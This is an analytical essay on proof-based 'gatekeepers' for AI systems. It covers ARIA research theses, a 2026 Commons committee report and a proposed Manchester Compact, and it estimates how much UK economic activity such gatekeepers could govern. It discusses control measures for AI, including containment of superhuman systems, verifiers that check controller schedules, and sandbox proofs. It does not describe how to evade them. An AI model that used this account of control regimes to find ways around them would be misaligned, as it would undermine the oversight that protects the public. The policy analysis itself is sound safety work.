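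Ammann has given up on timely consensus about gatekeepers, but British politicians have since moved towards requiring outside checks on AI systems. The Commons committee published its report on 18 November 2026 and found ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including a "lack of independent verification of safety claims" and an "absence of safety-proof evidence before release".

The committee wants mandatory safety assessments with independent scrutiny before anyone deploys a high-risk system, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It isn't asking for mathematical proofs. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its systems meet it.

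Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence. A separate regulator could require independent verification, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers would have to give evaluators meaningful access and have a system reassessed if its capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially.

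This is structured much like a gatekeeper requirement. Someone accountable sets the limit, someone independent checks the evidence, a system that fails the check stays out of use, and approval lapses when the system changes. The plan goes further by also letting the regulator pause high-risk training and testing.

The main difference is the evidence needed for approval. A gatekeeper requires a proof, but an evaluator under the committee's plan could approve a model based on the tests and red-teaming that Dalrymple criticised in 2024. The plan also covers general-purpose models, which are too open-ended for a gatekeeper. A regulator could accept a proof where one exists, for example for a sandbox that contains an AI agent. The law could therefore create some demand for ARIA's tools without requiring them.

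The committee can only recommend legislation, and a British law would have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. It also warns that developers cannot easily control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after releasing them. These are good reasons to protect the targets as well, whatever Parliament decides.

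International talks are more active than when Ammann wrote. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, one of the compact's four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Byrne (2026) says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the committee he chairs set out many of the same principles a fortnight earlier.

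As in the 2024 game, the obstacle is that an agreement is worth little if a leading player prefers to race. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and made winning the AI race against China a national priority. Even a successful compact would commit countries to independent checks rather than proofs, so it would not refute Ammann's judgement about gatekeepers. Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, about a month before ARIA's programme ends.

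## How much activity gatekeepers would govern

Neither of ARIA's theses states what share of the economy gatekeepers would govern. Dalrymple expressed the value of guaranteed systems only as a fraction of what unconstrained AI would produce, and Ammann gives only the benefit she seeks from a single application. Any figure for the whole economy is therefore an inference. For Britain, defensible figures range from about 0.1% to more than half, depending on what one counts.

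This table compares the main cases. The rows for the grid and for medicines assume that somebody finishes what the first-round projects started.

| Case | Systems covered | Value covered | Decisions checked | Duration | Who sets the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | One operator's AI controller | Savings on balancing costs of over £3bn a year | Every schedule; fast responses only in advance | As long as the operator uses it | The operator and its regulator |
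| Medicine supply chains | Planning tools at companies that want them | Nobody has measured it | Every recommendation, before staff decide | As long as the company uses them | The company, within medicines law |
| 2024 agreement | All superhuman AI belonging to the parties | More than 5% of unconstrained AI's value; 16.9% in the central case | All actions of guaranteed systems, in advance or one at a time | Under 15 years for the restriction; no end date for the assurance mechanism | Stakeholders in each application, within international norms |
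| Universal proof-checking hardware | Every program on powerful hardware | No estimate | Each program before it runs, and dangerous physical actions | No end date | People, to standards that society agrees on |
| 2026 thesis | Components and controllers whose users choose them | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year for each application | Code before installation; later, some plans and control actions | No end date, though ARIA's programme ends in 2027 | Each project and its customers, ideally with the affected public |

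Only the agreement and the hardware rule would bind a developer who later found a gatekeeper inconvenient. In the other cases, coverage would depend on what users choose to install.

### Counting systems

Under the 2024 agreement, gatekeepers would cover all of the parties' superhuman AI. What share of all AI this represents is much harder to work out. Suppose the parties run 20 superhuman systems and 100,000 ordinary ones. Gatekeepers would cover all the superhuman systems but only 0.02% of the total. If the negotiators lowered the threshold to include another 1,000 systems, coverage would rise to about 1% without any change in the technology.

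The share also depends on what counts as one system. In the 2024 plan, the superhuman AI would stay in containment and design narrow agents, each with its own guarantee. If each of the 20 superhuman systems designed 50 agents, there would be 1,000 certified agents. If one of those agents controlled car chargers, there might be 100,000 copies of it. The same arrangement could therefore cover 20, 1,000 or more than 100,000 systems. Counting only the superhuman systems is probably the best guide to safety, because the agreement exists to contain them.

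Countries that stay out of the agreement matter more than any of this. If one of them ran five superhuman systems, the agreement would cover 20 of 25 worldwide, or 80%. The uncovered 20% could still account for most of the risk, because a single unrestricted system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Five per cent of what?

The interim value share of 5% to 17% is a fraction of the value that unconstrained AI would produce, so it isn't the share of GDP that gatekeepers would govern. If unconstrained AI added 20% to GDP, guaranteed systems would add between 1% and 3.4%.

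Britain's industries produced gross value added (GVA) of £2,497bn in 2023, according to the country's statistics office (ONS, 2025). GVA is the value of what industries produce minus the goods and services they use up, and it differs from GDP only by some taxes and subsidies. Between 1% and 3.4% of the 2023 total is £25bn to £85bn a year.

The 20% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. If unconstrained AI would add 5% to GDP, guaranteed systems would add 0.25% to 0.85%. The interim value share equals the gain from guaranteed systems as a share of today's GDP only if unconstrained AI would double GDP.

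It is also unclear what Dalrymple meant by value. In the appendix to his thesis he treats the share as a fraction of economic value or utility, but under his chart he calls it a fraction of the net profit of unconstrained AI. Profit excludes wages, which are part of GDP, and customers' gains from lower prices. An AI system that halved the cost of electricity might earn its owner very little if competitors quickly copied it. A 5% share of profit could therefore correspond to a much larger or smaller share of GDP.

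The restriction is also temporary, lasting 10 years in Dalrymple's central case. At his discount rate, those years account for about 40% of all the value that unconstrained AI would ever produce. The other 60% would come after the parties had released superhuman agents. Gatekeepers would govern that later activity only for as long as the assurance mechanism lasts.

### Every instruction, a few per cent of the cost

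GDP figures of this kind measure what AI adds to the economy, which can be far less than the activity it controls. If a certified controller cut Britain's balancing costs by 3%, it would save £90m a year, or about 0.004% of GVA. The balancing costs themselves equal about 0.12% of GVA. The whole electricity industry accounts for about 1.5%, based on the UK government's *UK Energy in Brief 2026* (2026), which puts the energy industries at 2.7% of GVA in 2025 and electricity at 56% of that. Any of these three percentages could be given as the controller's share of the economy, and the largest is about 400 times the smallest.

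The controller might govern all of electricity dispatch, measured by the number of decisions. If it draws up a schedule every five minutes, the gatekeeper checks 105,120 schedules a year. If each schedule has instructions for 500 power stations and batteries, that is nearly 53 million instructions a year.

Most of those checks would change nothing. If the verifier rejects one schedule in a thousand, the backup controller takes over about 105 times a year, and the main controller carries out its proposed schedule the other 105,015 times. The number of rejections somewhat understates the gatekeeper's influence, because the main controller would already have learned in training to propose schedules that pass.

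The number of decisions is also a poor measure of their importance. The batteries that respond within a second of a power station failing do the most to prevent a blackout, but a proof covers them in advance, so they add no individual checks. A drug company might put one factory plan a year through a gatekeeper, but that plan could commit it to spending hundreds of millions of pounds. A regulator's single decision on the acceptable risk of a blackout constrains every schedule until somebody changes the limit.

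Decision counts are still useful for comparing two ways of running the same application. If staff used to approve every schedule and a gatekeeper now does, control has shifted a great deal, even if the savings are small.

### A ceiling from the national accounts

Ammann's 2026 thesis lists 39 kinds of application in seven groups, from cryptographic libraries to hospital triage. Adding up the industries that contain most of these applications gives a rough ceiling on how much activity gatekeepers could govern if every industry she has in mind chose to adopt them.

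| Industry group | Share of UK GVA, 2023 | Uses on Ammann's list | Other work in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, including energy and water | 13.5% | Industrial process control, grid dispatch, water operations | Product design, purchasing, marketing |
| Construction and agriculture | 6.7% | Construction scheduling | Building work, farming |
| Distribution, transport, hotels and restaurants | 16.1% | Signalling, airspace management, inventory | Serving customers |
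| Government, health and education | 18.9% | Triage, health records | Nursing, teaching, policing |
| Digital sector | 6.7% | Verified software, telecoms networks | Film, television, publishing |
| Total | about 62% | | |

Most of these shares come directly from the 2023 accounts. The share for construction and agriculture is what remains after subtracting production and services, which made up 79.8% of the economy that year (ONS, 2026). The digital sector's share uses a UK government estimate of £168.5bn, which statisticians recently raised from £153.5bn.

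The total is about £1.5 trillion, with some double counting because the UK government's *Economic estimates digital sector annual 2010 to 2024* includes electronics factories and computer wholesalers in the digital sector, and they also belong to production and distribution. But the total leaves out research companies, although Ammann lists R&D planning. Adding the professional, scientific and support industries, at 13.6%, would raise the ceiling to about three quarters of the economy, but it would include lawyers and accountants as well as research companies.

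Industry figures are also imprecise because statisticians classify companies by their main business. A gatekeeper on a retailer's food-production line, for example, would count under retail. ONS found that service companies make a substantial share of Britain's manufactured goods, and it raised its estimate of such secondary production from 6.3% to 8.4% of total output in 2023. The choice between output and gross value added also matters. Manufacturing accounted for 13.1% of Britain's output in 2024 but only 8.6% of its gross value added, because factories buy so many of their inputs. A gatekeeper that checks a batch of medicine protects the ingredients too, so output may be the better measure in such cases.

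### Why the ceiling is too high

Most work in these industries is not automated control. A hospital could use a certified triage tool, but its nurses and cleaners would do nearly all of their work outside it. A better estimate has to multiply the ceiling by several fractions:

```
share governed  =  industries on the list
                   × part of their activity that software could plan or control
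                   × part of that activity which AI handles
                   × part of that AI which runs behind a gatekeeper

                =  62% × 20% × 50% × 10%   ≈   0.6%
```

Only the 62% comes from official statistics. The other three numbers are guesses, chosen to show how quickly the ceiling shrinks. If a law required gatekeepers for all of this AI, the last factor would become 100% and the share would rise to about 6%.

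Another estimate starts from ARIA's target of hundreds of millions of pounds a year for a single application. If all 39 entries on Ammann's list met that target, at £200m to £900m each, the total would be £7.8bn to £35bn, or 0.3% to 1.4% of GVA. Some entries overlap, such as supply chains and vaccine supply chains, so the total probably counts some benefits twice.

Only some of the 39 entries would be gatekeepers over working AI systems. Fifteen concern software and hardware, where a proof usually covers the product before anyone installs it, as with the verified firewall. Ten concern scientific models and data. For the models, Ammann says that the goal is not certified autonomy and that the checks may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. For example, a checker could show that the parts of a climate model don't contradict one another without showing that its forecast is right.

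That leaves 14 entries in which AI would control equipment or recommend operating decisions. At the same £200m to £900m each, they would be worth £2.8bn to £12.6bn a year, or 0.1% to 0.5% of GVA. This is the most cautious estimate and the closest to what people usually mean by a gatekeeper. It would be too low if a few applications turned out to be worth billions, as Dalrymple hoped in 2024. Reaching 1% of GVA would take about 83 applications worth £300m each.

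The ceiling also includes some of the fields Dalrymple set apart in 2024, which were entertainment, media, advertising and sales. No official category matches his list. The nearest is the creative industries, which includes software and leaves out shops. That category made up about 5.5% of GVA in 2024, according to The Creative Industries' *Growth in creative industries is four times UK average* (2026).

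Sales makes a bigger difference, because wholesale and retail are in the same group as transport. Dropping the whole group would cut the ceiling from 62% to 46%, but it would also remove railway signalling and air traffic control. In practice, gatekeepers would govern only some of the activities within a company. A supermarket could use one for its refrigerated deliveries but not for its advertising.

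The creative industries grew by about 60% between 2010 and 2024, while the whole economy grew by about 24%. If the creative industries and similar fields keep growing faster than the rest, gatekeepers could spread within their own fields and still govern a shrinking share of the economy. Fields like the creative industries would be exempt from gatekeepers only where adoption is voluntary.

### Where it may be too low

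GVA leaves out what an industry's customers would lose without it. British industries add about £6.8bn of value a day, of which electricity accounts for about £100m. If a national blackout stopped half of all activity for a day, the immediate loss would be £3.4bn, more than thirty times the electricity industry's own contribution. Companies would make up some of that loss later. Banks and estate agents, which are outside the 62%, would also lose business.

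Trouble at one company can show up in national statistics. British production fell by 2.0% in September 2025, mainly because a cyberattack halted operations at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, according to *UK quarterly GDP 3rd quarter 2025*, a summary of official figures by the manufacturing trade body MTA. Production is 13.5% of the economy, so the fall equalled about 0.27% of that month's GVA. GDP still grew by 0.1% over the quarter, so other companies were evidently able to carry on, which they could not have done in a national blackout.

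A gatekeeper on shared infrastructure protects much more activity than its industry's share of the economy suggests, though it does not govern all of that activity. A certified grid controller limits the risk that a bank loses power and does not affect which loans the bank makes. Counting the bank's output would measure how many people benefit from the gatekeeper, but it would greatly exaggerate how much of the economy operates under proofs. The wide benefit is a good reason to start with infrastructure.

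### One regime or many gatekeepers

If gatekeepers spread to a thousand applications, they could be a thousand separate safeguards or a single system of control over AI. The estimates for Ammann's list add up applications, which treats the gatekeepers as separate.

Each gatekeeper would have its own world model and specification, so a proof about a power grid would not cover a hospital. Ammann's comparison of the programme's common language to SQL fits this separation, because banks and hospitals both use SQL without being governed by its designers. The toolkit is open source by default, so any company or country could keep its own version. The database she describes would also be decentralised. Each AI agent would work on its own copy and pass on its changes later, so the agents would not all depend on a central computer.

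However, in 2024 Dalrymple called the workflow a potentially "viable, universal solution" for safeguarding many uses of AI. He wanted rival developers to share a proof checker, a modelling language and a set of international norms. If the norms applied to every certificate, whoever wrote them would influence all thousand applications.

Suppose an international body tightens the acceptable risk of serious harm from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ a year. Under common norms, the body has authority over all thousand operators, and any that can't prove they meet the new limit have to switch their AI off. If the operators share only tools, the new limit binds nobody until a regulator or customer adopts it. In both cases, a bug in the shared proof checker would cast doubt on every certificate.

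By this test, the 2024 agreement would be one regime, while the 2026 thesis describes many gatekeepers with shared tools. Those tools could still lead to a single regime without a treaty. Ammann points out that a proof's value depends on who is willing to act on it, and one of her examples is a regulator who accepts a vendor's safety case. If the regulators for energy, transport and health all accepted the same kind of certificate, with the same standard assumptions, a company might find it hard to sell a controller without one.

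Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. A drug company could use one to convince a regulator that its production controller meets the specification while keeping the recipe secret. That would remove one of the main reasons companies resist outside checks, so regulators could check many more of them.

Ammann wants the specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Separate gatekeepers make this easier because it is possible to identify and consult, for example, the people who live below a reservoir. She is also interested in bargaining methods that work when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. But if each group sets only its own limit, nobody is responsible for the total risk, and many acceptable risks may add up to one that the public would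 reject. A single regime could limit the total, but people who disagree about risk would have to live under the same rules.

### AI that already runs without proofs

Gatekeepers would start from close to zero, because neither ARIA's grid project nor its supply-chain project put one into production. AI without proofs is already used in similar fields. Emerald AI's software managed the power use of processors in a London data centre during a live trial, and WSP uses Mind Foundry's software to inspect structures.

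The gap is probably wider in programming. Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. Her example, the 16,000-line toolkit, doesn't show how much unverified code companies run. Still, anyone can ask an agent for a program, and very few people could prove the result is correct.

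Surveys that count the firms using AI are hard to compare with any of the estimates for gatekeepers, because they would count a grid operator that let AI run the national network the same as a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot. Adoption could be high while AI controls very little that is dangerous, or low even though everybody depends on a few AI systems. A better comparison would measure, for each kind of decision, how often AI makes it and how often somebody has proved a limit on the harm.

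In the formula for the share governed, uncertified adoption raises the part of activity that AI handles and lowers the part of AI behind a gatekeeper. If AI handled all controllable activity instead of half, and the number of gatekeepers stayed the same, gatekeepers would still govern 0.6% of the economy, but their share of the AI would fall from 10% to 5%.

Gatekeepers could take a long time to catch up with uncertified AI applications. Suppose there is one gatekeeper for every hundred comparable applications without one, and the number of gatekeepers doubles every year while the number of uncertified applications grows by half. The two numbers would be equal after about 16 years, longer than the whole restriction in the 2024 plan. If the uncertified applications also doubled every year, gatekeepers would never catch up.

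Gatekeepers have a much better chance of covering most of the AI in fields where unreliability still keeps AI out. Dalrymple required a first application to be in such a field. If the operators there insisted on a proof before using AI, gatekeepers would cover all of the field's AI from the beginning, however small the field was. Ammann makes a related argument, that society loses the benefits of AI applications that organisations don't trust enough to adopt. Gatekeepers could therefore cover most of the AI in a few cautious industries and almost none elsewhere.

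How much activity gatekeepers would govern depends on whether cautious industries stay cautious. Dalrymple wrote that the safety of a system does not matter unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives. For a grid operator in 2024, the alternative was mostly its own staff and existing software. Each successful trial of uncertified AI makes such AI a more realistic alternative, and the cost of a gatekeeper is harder to justify when a tool without one already seems to work. A serious accident could have the opposite effect.

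A legal requirement would raise coverage faster than voluntary adoption, but a law that required proofs would have to either exempt or ban general-purpose chatbots, which no world model covers. An exemption looks far more likely, and it would leave conversation, one of the most familiar uses of AI, outside the gatekeepers' control.
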